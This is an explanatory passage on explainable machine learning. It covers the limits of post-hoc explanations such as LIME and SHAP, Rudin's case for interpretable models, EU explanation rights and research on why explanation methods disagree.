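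1. The law values explanations because they help people trust a system, contest a decision or get a better result next time. A false explanation does not serve these purposes.
2. When interests conflict, the explainer benefits from an explanation that the recipient can't use against it.
3. A complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision, so nobody can prove that one plausible explanation is the correct one.
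4. The explainer controls the choice of method, its settings, the exact form of the model and the data used for comparison, all of which affect the explanation.
5. An examiner who can't query the model can't check the explanation. One who can query it can test the decisions directly and doesn't need the explanation.

They concluded that explanations of single decisions are pointless or even harmful in such contexts, because an explanation can make an arbitrary or unfair decision look objective.

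There is strong evidence that whoever explains a model's decision can choose among many explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant in the German Credit data. In a simple example with two population groups, they moved nearly all of SHAP's attribution from one feature to another by changing only the people with whom it compared an individual, and a bank could defend either comparison.

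The claim that there is no true reason is more open to dispute. It is plausible when the question is exactly how much income or debt contributed to a decision. But whether a model uses race at all is often a fact, as it was for the bail model, and an explanation that implies otherwise is misleading even if many other explanations are plausible.

The last premise is also narrower than it first appears. Bordt and colleagues accepted that an examiner's own tests might resemble explanation methods, and they thought it essential that the examiner design and run them. Their objection is therefore mainly to explanations that the company supplies. An auditor who runs LIME or SHAP independently avoids that objection but is still exposed to the attacks on those methods.

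### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read, at least for high-stakes decisions. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the company could use the explanation instead. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof shows that a perfect match is possible when features duplicate each other, but that strengthens Rudin's practical case for readable models. The bail explanation with a fidelity of 98.2% was a readable set of rules without race or gender, and a court could have considered using it in place of the model. Its results would still have differed by race about as much as the model's did, but everyone could have seen the rules that produced them.

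Many people assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin denied this for data with meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of arrests, and COMPAS was her main example. It uses more than 130 factors. CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of rules, produced a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for people in any of these groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
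- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- people with more than three earlier offences

It predicts no arrest for anyone else. On the Broward County data, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. The longer questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of completed questionnaires will contain at least one error.

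A readable model can still be unfair. The CORELS rules treat young men differently from young women, and gender was one of the two features that Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students most wanted to exclude. The rules also use the number of earlier offences, which is correlated with race. But a defendant's lawyer can read these rules and object to them without first establishing what the model does.

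Rudin acknowledged that readable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies can earn more from secret ones. COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it, according to its documentation. She therefore suggested banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

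In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an AIhub interview from August 2026, Rudin added a theoretical reason to expect such models to exist. Data about loans, crime and health are noisy, since people with identical records often have different outcomes. She and her collaborators have proved that, under quite general conditions, simple models can perform as well as complex ones on such data. Noisy data also usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called a Rashomon set, and some of these are likely to be simple or to meet a fairness requirement.

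She accepts black boxes when mistakes matter little, as in advertising, or when a person can check the output, as when software outlines organs in a medical image. She also said that nobody yet knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what interpretability would mean for them. Her case is therefore strongest for tabular data, which most of the experiments so far have used.

### Cooperative uses and audits with access

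Developers who want to find their own mistakes have no reason to choose a misleading explanation. One such mistake, found with LIME, was a newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting." Rudin described a similar case in medicine, where a neural network had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She wrote that a readable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have revealed the problem.

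Bordt and colleagues also accepted post-hoc explanations for debugging and scientific research, and to some extent for medical diagnosis. Their medical example is a company that develops software for detecting skin cancer together with the doctors who will use it. The relationship seems cooperative during development, but the company also wants to sell the software and may be less open about its weaknesses once a hospital considers buying it.

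Bordt and colleagues recommended that examiners test the model directly in adversarial cases. An examiner who can only query the model can run it on an independent set of records and compare approval rates or error rates between groups. An examiner who also has the code and training data can see which features go into the model and retrain it with different settings. This is powerful in principle, but it takes staff and money, and a company can still defend many questionable choices as reasonable. Bordt and colleagues did not claim that querying alone would reveal everything that matters legally.

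### Adapting the model so that its explanation can be checked

Lakkaraju's group has also tried to change the model itself. To test whether a model uses the sky to recognise camels, one can paint over the sky and see whether the output changes. But a camel under a flat grey patch is an out-of-distribution input, and the model may react to the patch even if it had ignored the sky. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) introduces Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), which trains the model not to react to such patches.

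DiET looks for the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve the output. In symbols, it chooses the mask *m* with the fewest ones for which, on average over the replacement colours *q*,

|f(m·x + (1 − m)·q) − f(x)| ≤ ε

The mask is 1 for each pixel of the image *x* that stays and 0 for each pixel that *q* replaces, and ε is the largest allowed change in output. DiET starts with a copy of the original model and a mask that keeps the whole image. It shrinks the mask as far as it can without changing the copy's output much. Then it trains the copy to give the same output for the masked image as for the full one, while keeping its outputs close to the original model's. It repeats these two steps until only the important pixels remain.

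To check the results, Bhalla and colleagues added a faint patch of noise to every healthy image in a set of chest X-rays. The model learned to rely on the patch alone. When the researchers moved the patch to the pneumonia images, accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. They then measured how well each explanation's most important pixels overlapped with the patch, on a scale from 0 to 1. DiET scored 0.82, the best of four gradient-based methods scored 0.53, and the other three scored below 0.05. In a harder test with handwritten digits, DiET's lead was smaller, at 0.46 to 0.39. DiET also performed well when the researchers trained models to give misleading gradients.

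The adapted models agreed with the originals on at least 99.5% of the images, but this again measures fidelity and doesn't prove that the originals relied on the same pixels as the adapted versions. For an audit, the safest course would be to require the company to deploy the adapted model, so that the explanation describes the model that makes the decisions.

DiET also needs full access to the model and its training data, and Bhalla and colleagues tested it only on images. Their proof that the method can find the right features assumes that no feature merely repeats information from another, which is false when postcode duplicates race.

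### What European law requires

According to Bordt and colleagues, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains no general right to an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 require organisations that make automated decisions about people to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is permitted because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. An explicit right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding in the way that the articles are.

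In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to settle what these provisions require. In February 2025, the court ruled in case C-203/22 that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The word "actually" suggests that a merely plausible explanation isn't enough.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring and many uses in employment, education and law enforcement. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.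 Unlike Article 22 of the data protection law, Article 86 is not limited to fully automated decisions, so it can apply when a loan officer makes the final choice. Article 86 does not set a standard for measuring whether an explanation is faithful.

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) then amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the amendment's number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports that it postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date does not directly change. But the postponed part includes Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. The right therefore seems to have applied formally since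 August 2026, but people may be unable to rely on it until December 2027.

Lakkaraju told AI2050 that researchers don't yet have the tools to do what such laws require, and that the task has become harder as models have grown more complex. She sees her work as an attempt to close this gap from the technical side, including where the right to an explanation conflicts with the right to have personal data deleted. Bordt and colleagues were less hopeful about technical solutions, because a better explanation method gives a company no reason to use it honestly. Lakkaraju also wants policymakers and researchers to work out together what is feasible, but she said academics have little incentive to do so, because another machine-learning paper helps their careers more than a meeting that changes a regulation.

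## When explanation methods disagree

Explanations can mislead even when nobody is trying to deceive, because different methods can explain the same prediction differently, with no way to tell which to trust. Suppose a loan officer runs LIME and SHAP on the same rejected application, and LIME ranks income first while SHAP ranks existing debt first. Both programs worked as intended, but the officer must decide what to tell the applicant. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about it, measured how far six methods disagree, and studied how people choose between conflicting explanations.

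### What data scientists count as disagreement

The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists from three American technology and financial companies for half an hour each. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. These figures may be too high for data scientists in general, because the researchers recruited participants through the companies' explainable machine-learning groups.

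Twenty-four of the 25 data scientists thought the raw scores of different methods were not directly comparable. LIME and SHAP calculate their scores differently, so a score of 0.4 from one and 0.1 from the other don't necessarily conflict. The data scientists instead compared the conclusions they would draw. Twenty-one looked at which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. Nineteen checked whether a feature pushed the prediction in the same direction in each explanation, 18 checked the order of the top features, and 16 checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score.

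One participant had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan denial and another in which it counted against the denial. The participant would trust the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second, so their judgment of the model depended on which explanation method they believed.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Two explanations of one defendant's high-risk rating can illustrate them. A plus sign means that the feature raised the rating, and a minus sign means that the feature lowered it.

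| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior offences (+) | Prior offences (+) |
| 2 | Age (−) | Race (−) |
| 3 | Race (+) | Age (−) |

Four of the measures use only the top *k* features of each explanation (here, *k* = 3), ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The other two use whatever features the analyst selects, in this case the same three.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
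|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top *k* features that are in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that are in both lists at the same rank | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that are in both lists with the same rank and sign | 1/3 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that are in the same order in both lists | 2/3 |
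| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient, from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones | 0.5 |

Prior offences come before age and before race in both lists, so only the pair of age and race is in a different order. Spearman's coefficient for *n* features is

1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Age and race each move by one rank, which gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

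An analyst who wants to know only which features matter would see perfect agreement in this example, while an auditor looking for racial bias would see two opposite accounts of race. Rank agreement is also a harsh measure, because two neighbouring features that swap places both count as complete misses. Krishna and colleagues tried a version that gives partial credit for nearby ranks, which would score this example 0.78 instead of 0.33. It also showed more agreement on the COMPAS data.

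Chance alone produces some agreement. The version of COMPAS in this study had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two lists of five out of seven must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. Random rankings would average 0.71 on feature agreement but only 0.14 on rank agreement. High feature agreement is therefore much less impressive than high rank agreement.

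### How far six methods disagreed

The experiment compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. The simplest, Gradient, computes how steeply the output rises or falls with each feature. SmoothGrad averages those slopes over points around the input. Gradient×Input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a path from a baseline, such as all zeros, to the input, and multiplies the average by the feature's difference from the baseline.

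The researchers applied these methods to six kinds of model and four datasets: COMPAS, German Credit, a collection of news sentences and a collection of photographs. For LIME, Kernel SHAP and similar methods, they increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so random sampling cannot account for most of the disagreement.

Lakkaraju's group compared how six explanation methods ranked features for a neural network on the COMPAS dataset, computing the rank correlation between every pair of methods. Ten of the 15 pairs had negative correlations for several defendants, meaning that the two rankings were closer to reversed than to identical. Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second.

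For the news sentences, the researchers compared the 11 most important words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two methods put in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings would score about 0.02. Agreement was higher when the researchers counted shared top words regardless of order. Gradient and Gradient×Input, for example, had 61% of their top words in common.

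LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. Both methods scored whole regions that the dataset had already outlined. The gradient methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between two of them, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. Agreeing on the order of a few regions is much easier than agreeing on the order of tens of thousands of pixels, so these results don't show that LIME and Kernel SHAP are more reliable.

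Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suspected that the number of features was the reason, but their follow-up only weakly supports this. Across four tabular datasets with up to 128 features, they found no drastic change in disagreement, although LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed noticeably less with the other methods on the largest dataset.

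The explanation methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression, a simple model whose weights an analyst can read directly. The neural networks were also slightly less accurate, at 73% against 75% on COMPAS and 64% against 65% on German Credit. An analyst with these two datasets could have avoided the problem by using the simpler model, as Rudin recommends.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

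Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of charts that explained the neural network's predictions for COMPAS defendants. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated most closely. Even so, participants said in 68% of their answers that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

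The participants then said which explanation they would rely on. In 38% of cases they answered that it depended. Of the reasons they gave for their choices, 33% concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. In 32%, one explanation matched the participant's intuition better, and in 23%, the participant thought LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. None of these reasons involved checking the explanation against the model. But the participants had only the charts and could not query the network, and some complained that they needed more information, so the study could not show whether they would have checked if they could.

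Choosing an explanation by intuition favours plausibility over faithfulness. One participant noticed that a Gradient×Input chart gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might indicate biased data. Someone who expected a sensible model to rely on prior offences might have rejected the same chart as implausible. If the model did depend on race, that person would have rejected the explanation that showed it.

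The participants' accounts of their own work are better evidence of what happens in practice. Twenty had used explanation methods, 19 of them answered the questions about disagreement, and 14 had encountered it. Of those 14, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or one with well-documented software, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring a property such as fidelity. The paper prominently reports that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure, which is 12 of the 14 people.

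A later survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, a somewhat larger group, supports the finding. It appears in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include both Lakkaraju and Rudin. Respondents who used feature attribution named 16 techniques. When choosing a method, 53% of respondents considered ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% considered popularity, and only 29% considered whether rigorous research supported it. Asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

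About three quarters of the respondents nevertheless said that explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warned that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. The number of methods also keeps growing. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve.

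### What a disagreement proves

Two conflicting explanations can both be correct if the methods measure different things, so a conflict alone is not a reason to distrust them. Suppose a lender's model computes a score as 2 × income + 1 × savings, and an applicant has an income of 1 and savings of 5, in suitable units. Gradient and Gradient×Input both describe this formula correctly but rank the features differently. Gradient ranks income first because a small increase in income raises the score twice as fast as the same increase in savings. Gradient×Input ranks savings first because savings contribute 5 points to the score and income contributes 2. Even explanations with opposite signs can both be right. In the bicycle-rental example, ordinary SHAP and Neighbourhood SHAP gave temperature opposite signs because they compared a warm day with different sets of days.

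Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argued that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attributions is correct, because each depends on choices such as what replaces a missing feature and which inputs count as near. They want researchers to report those choices with the result. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, rejected the search for a single best technique, because people want explanations for different purposes. For example, a rejected applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know that age counted against them, but knowing this won't help them get a better result next time, because they can't change their age. The philosopher Will Fleisher (2023) compared explanation methods to idealised scientific models, which deliberately simplify what they describe, and argued that this partly alleviates the disagreement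 problem.

These arguments justify the methods better than they justify the way people use them. The loan officer wants to know which features were responsible for the rejection. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), researchers present LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods as answers to that question, but the methods estimate how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, or how much a feature contributes relative to a baseline the analyst chose. An officer who sees two charts of "importance" cannot tell that they measure different quantities, or whether either quantity is the one that matters to the applicant.

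Disagreement is stronger evidence of a fault when the method, its settings, the model and the prediction are the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP on one prediction differ substantially, partly because the software estimates Shapley values from random samples. The runs estimate the same quantity, so these differences are errors. An analyst can detect them by rerunning the method and can usually reduce them by taking more samples.

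Differences between two settings of one method are harder to interpret, because one setting may be poor or each may compare an image with a different baseline. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the choice of perturbation affects attributions for models that detect floods in radar images.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types and found that attributions can also differ between models that make the same predictions. This is not necessarily a fault. In a town where race and postcode match perfectly, a model that uses race and one that uses postcode make the same decisions, but a faithful method should explain them differently.

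Agreement doesn't prove that an explanation is right. LIME and SHAP both query a model on unrealistic records, and some of the classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool SHAP also fooled LIME. An auditor could therefore have seen the two explanations agree when both were wrong. Gradient and SmoothGrad agree largely because they compute nearly the same thing. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is more informative, because the result is less likely to be a quirk of one method.

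Some researchers treat disagreement as useful information. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, on the view that differences between methods can give insight into a model's behaviour. *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a review of failures in the field, cites work that treats disagreement as a sign that the classifier itself isn't robust, and so as a good place to start an audit.

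That approach suits analysts who study their own models. When interests conflict, disagreement between methods adds to the freedom that Bordt and colleagues objected to. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes one loan applicant for whom a bank could have included any feature in the explanation by switching counterfactual algorithms. A regulator could remove some of this freedom by prescribing the method and its settings in advance, but would then have to decide which question the explanation should answer.

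### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, proposed changing the model instead of the explanation methods. Training normally adjusts a neural network to reduce its prediction errors. Their technique, called PEAR, also penalises the network when two methods explain its predictions differently. In simplified form, training minimises

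(1 − λ) · E + λ · D

where *E* is the prediction error, *D* is the disagreement between the two explanations, and λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight of the penalty. *D* depends on the correlation of the scores as well as the correlation of the ranks, because two explanations can have nearly equal scores in a different order, or the same order with very different scores. The researchers used Gradient and Integrated Gradients for the penalty, since training requires methods whose results change smoothly with the network's weights.

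They tested PEAR on three tabular datasets, covering bank marketing, Californian housing and electricity. With λ at 0.5, pairwise rank agreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients on the housing data rose from 87% to 96% for records outside the training set. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although the penalty included neither method. The network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on the electricity data and remained more accurate than logistic regression on all three datasets.

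A network might achieve this by making every method equally uninformative. To check, Schwarzschild and colleagues added features made of random numbers, which a good explanation should rank low. On the electricity data, at least one random feature appeared among LIME's top five in 11.8% of explanations after ordinary training and 9.1% after PEAR. For SmoothGrad on the marketing data, the share fell from 43.1% to under 1%. Random rankings would have produced a share of over 98%.

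The researchers also found that PEAR made the networks behave more like linear models, which are easier to explain. That alone doesn't account for the improvement. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, made the networks similarly close to linear but hardly increased agreement.

PEAR makes the choice of method matter less for a new model, but it doesn't show which explanation of an existing model is right. A bank that has already rejected an applicant can't account for that decision by training a different network and explaining the new one. The random-feature test shows that the methods mostly ignore features with no predictive value, but not that they divide the credit correctly among the rest. Bhalla and colleagues had a stricter test for DiET, because they had planted a patch in the X-rays and knew that the model relied on it.

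Training a network so that explanation methods agree also makes their agreement less useful as evidence. Agreement between Gradient and Integrated Gradients on an ordinary network is a modest reason to think the result isn't a quirk of either method, but an auditor learns much less from it if the developer trained the network to produce it. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that agreement doesn't inherently make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether people make better judgements about models trained this way.

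### Finding groups in which the methods agree

A more recent approach leaves the model unchanged. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) traced disagreement to differences in how methods credit features that act together and how they treat correlated features. GRANITE divides the data into groups in which these interactions and correlations are weak, and explains each group separately.

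In one of the researchers' examples, a model's output includes the term 3·x₁·x₂, where x₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ an attribution of zero, because its positive and negative effects cancel out. A method that keeps x₂ at its actual value gives x₁ the full 3·x₁·x₂. When GRANITE splits the data by x₂, the two methods agree, giving x₁ an attribution of 3·x₁ in one group and −3·x₁ in the other. The split also shows the analyst that the effect of x₁ depends on x₂.

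The researchers also tested GRANITE on three types of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so splitting the data by type of day removed much of the disagreement about the hour. Across all the comparisons, a single split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement. Three levels of splitting, which produce at most eight groups, left 2% to 16%.

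Herbinger and colleagues acknowledged that GRANITE works best when a feature's effect changes abruptly. If it changes gradually, the analyst may need so many groups that the result is hard to read. The bicycle comparisons did not include LIME or the gradient methods, so they do not show how much GRANITE would reduce the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores a similar idea for models that summarise text by explaining segments of a document separately.

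Splitting the data also limits the explanations to differences within each group. If GRANITE split loan applicants by race, everyone in a group would have the same race, so race would receive no credit. The methods would agree on this even if the model rejected every Black applicant. An auditor would have to notice that the split was by race and compare decisions between the groups.

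## Why explanations vary, and whether one method can be best

When LIME and SHAP rank an applicant's features differently, part of the difference may be due to chance, because both rely on random samples. Larger samples reduce this error. The other main cause, which larger samples don't fix, is that the two methods make different kinds of altered copies and so describe the model's behaviour over different sets of inputs. Lakkaraju's group has worked on both problems and built a benchmark to find out which methods are most faithful.

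### Chance differences between runs

Ordinary LIME might give income a coefficient of 0.3 without showing that the next run could give 0.1. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) introduced BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which report a 95% credible interval for each feature. This is a range that has a 95% chance of containing the coefficient, given the copies tried so far. For one COMPAS defendant, the intervals from 100 copies overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 copies, the intervals narrowed and being female stood out.

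Both methods treat the black box's output *y* for a copy *z* as the explanation's prediction plus an error:

y = φ·z + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

Here φ is the list of coefficients and π(z) is the nearness weight from LIME or Kernel SHAP. Copies with large weights have small expected errors, so they count for more. Before any queries, the method assumes that the coefficients are scattered around zero and assumes almost nothing about σ². Bayes' rule combines these assumptions with the recorded outputs to give a probability distribution for each coefficient. The centre of each distribution is the ordinary LIME or Kernel SHAP coefficient, so the Bayesian versions add an interval without changing the explanation.

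The same calculation predicts how many more copies the user needs. After *S* copies, the number still required is about

G = 4s² / [π̄ · (W/c)²] − S

where *s²* is the weighted squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight, and *c* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. *W* is the width the user will accept, which the formula measures from the estimate to either end. Suppose 200 copies gave an *s²* of 0.05 and an average weight of 0.5. A width of 0.05 would take about 415 more copies, and a width of 0.025 about 2,260 more, because halving the width quadruples the total. For pictures of handwritten fours, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 copies at the loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. Any fixed number of copies will therefore be wasteful for some predictions and too small for others.

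BayesLIME can also choose to query the copies whose outputs the current explanation predicts with the least certainty. For photographs of French bulldogs, explanations settled within a couple of hundred queries this way, compared with over a thousand for random copies.

Slack and his co-authors tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and counting how often they contained the coefficient computed from 10,000 copies. A perfect 95% interval would contain it 95% of the time. BayesLIME's intervals did so 95.5% of the time on COMPAS and 96.9% on German Credit, while BayesSHAP's were somewhat too narrow, at 87.9% and 89.6%. When the input changed slightly, the two methods' explanations were on average 53% more stable than those of LIME and SHAP, though BayesSHAP showed no significant improvement on German Credit.

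A user study gave weaker evidence. The researchers hid the parts of handwritten digits that each method ranked highest and asked 31 people to guess the digit. People guessed wrong 30.7% of the time when BayesLIME's choices were hidden and 25.7% of the time when LIME's were. But this is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it measures whether an explanation picks out what people need to recognise a digit, and the network may rely on something else.

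The intervals cover only the error from using too few copies. In the accuracy check, the "true" coefficient was the result of a larger LIME or SHAP run. If the model curves sharply near the input, the interval can be very narrow around the slope of a badly fitting line. BayesLIME estimates the size of that misfit separately, so a careful user would check both the interval and the misfit estimate. Slack and colleagues acknowledged that their 2020 attack would probably still work, in which case an auditor would see a narrow interval around the wrong answer.

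### What counts as near

The methods that Krishna and colleagues compared conflicted even with large samples. A model with a single feature is enough to show why. Let

f(x) = max(0, x − 1)

The model's output is 0 until *x* reaches 1 and then rises with a slope of 1. For an input of 0.9, Gradient returns 0 because tiny changes to the input don't affect the output. SmoothGrad averages the slopes at many noisy copies of the input. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, 46% of the copies land above 1, where the slope is 1, and the rest land where it is 0, so SmoothGrad returns about 0.46. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it would return 0.16, and with 0.05 only 0.02. All of these numbers describe the model correctly, each over a different range of inputs.

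A method like LIME instead fits a straight line to the outputs for the noisy copies. The least-squares line has slope

cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

where *a* is a noisy copy, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and cov is the covariance, which measures how far the output tends to be above its average when *a* is above its own. Stein's lemma, a result about the normal distribution, states that

cov(a, f(a)) = σ² · E[f′(a)]

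E[f′(a)] is the average slope over the noisy copies. The σ² cancels, so the fitted line has exactly the slope that SmoothGrad returns. The lemma follows from integration by parts, since the derivative of the standard normal density φ(t) is −t·φ(t). A direct calculation also confirms it in the example. With σ = 1, the covariance is the integral of t(t − 0.1)φ(t) over all *t* above 0.1. The t² part contributes 0.1·φ(0.1) + 0.46, and the other part subtracts 0.1·φ(0.1), leaving 0.46.

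Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved this for models with any number of continuous features. Their version of LIME, called C-LIME, draws copies from a normal distribution around the input, weights them equally and has no penalty for complexity. The standard LIME software differs, including by sorting continuous values into ranges by default, so the theorem doesn't show that ordinary LIME agrees with SmoothGrad. C-LIME and SmoothGrad themselves match only in the limit of many copies. In the experiments, SmoothGrad needed fewer copies than C-LIME to get close to the shared answer.

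The same paper gives a limit on how much these explanations can change between nearby inputs. If the model's slope never exceeds *M*, moving the input by a distance *r* changes the explanation by at most M·r/(2σ). In the example, moving the input from 0.9 to 1.1 raises SmoothGrad's value from 0.46 to 0.54, while Gradient's jumps from 0 to 1. More noise makes explanations steadier, but partly by hiding real changes in the model. The slope in this example does jump at 1, so Gradient would be better for someone who wanted to know the effect of small changes to the input.

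### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extended this idea to eight methods. Each one can be written as a search for the simple model *g* that makes

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

as small as possible. Here *x₀* is the input, ξ is the random change that produces a copy, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly *g* matches *f* on that copy. All eight methods use a linear *g*. They differ in the kind of change and in the loss, which compares either outputs (squared error) or slopes (gradient matching).

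The table includes each method's answer for max(0, x − 1). Methods that add noise use a noise level of 1, and those that replace missing features use 0 as the replacement. Occlusion replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output.

| Method | How it makes copies | What it matches | Answer at 0.9 | Answer at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes | 0 | 1 |
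| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise | Slopes | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| C-LIME | Adds normal noise | Outputs | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Gradient×Input | Scales the whole input by a number just below 1 | Slopes | 0 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes | 0 | 0.5 |
| LIME | Removes features at random, with LIME's weights | Outputs | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kernel SHAP | Removes features at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs | 0 | 0.5 |
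| Occlusion | Removes features one at a time | Outputs | 0 | 0.5 |

When Han and her co-authors ran the methods on a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy from 20 features, Gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations. LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input formed another group. The framework therefore explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues had measured. It doesn't cover some methods, including Grad-CAM, a popular technique for images.

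### The no-free-lunch theorem

If every method fits a simple model to a particular neighbourhood, none can be best for all neighbourhoods. Han and colleagues stated this as a theorem. Let *d* be the error that even the best simple model must make somewhere, given by

d = min over g of [max over x of ℓ(f, g, x)]

Then for any explanation, however well it fits one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest error is at least *d*.

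For max(0, x − 1) on inputs from −1 to 3, the best straight line is 0.5·x, which is off by 0.5 at −1, 1 and 3. Every other line is off by more than 0.5 somewhere. The flat line that Gradient gives at x = 0.9 matches the function up to x = 1 but is off by 2 at x = 3. In general, the explanation is one of the simple models, so it has an error of at least *d* at some input, and its maximum error is at least *d* in any neighbourhood that contains that input.

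The theorem assumes only that the loss is zero exactly when the explanation and the model agree throughout the neighbourhood, and that the explanation comes from the chosen family of simple models. If the black box also belongs to that family, *d* is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Even if it doesn't, any neighbourhood the user specifies has a best explanation, which is the closest fit there. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up on explanation, but it does mean that nobody can say which method is best until someone specifies which changes to the input matter.

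Han and colleagues suggested a rule for narrowing the choice. If the black box is itself a simple model, a method should recover it exactly. For the earlier score of 2 × income + 1 × savings, with an income of 1 and savings of 5, methods that add noise recover the weights 2 and 1. The others return the weights multiplied by the inputs, 2 and 5, and so fail the test. The recommendations depend on the type of data:

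- For continuous features, such as income, the rule favours Gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input also pass if one leaves out the multiplication by the input.
- For features that are either present or absent, it favours LIME, Kernel SHAP and Occlusion.
- For other discrete features, such as a number of earlier offences, none of the eight methods qualifies, and the user would have to design a new one.

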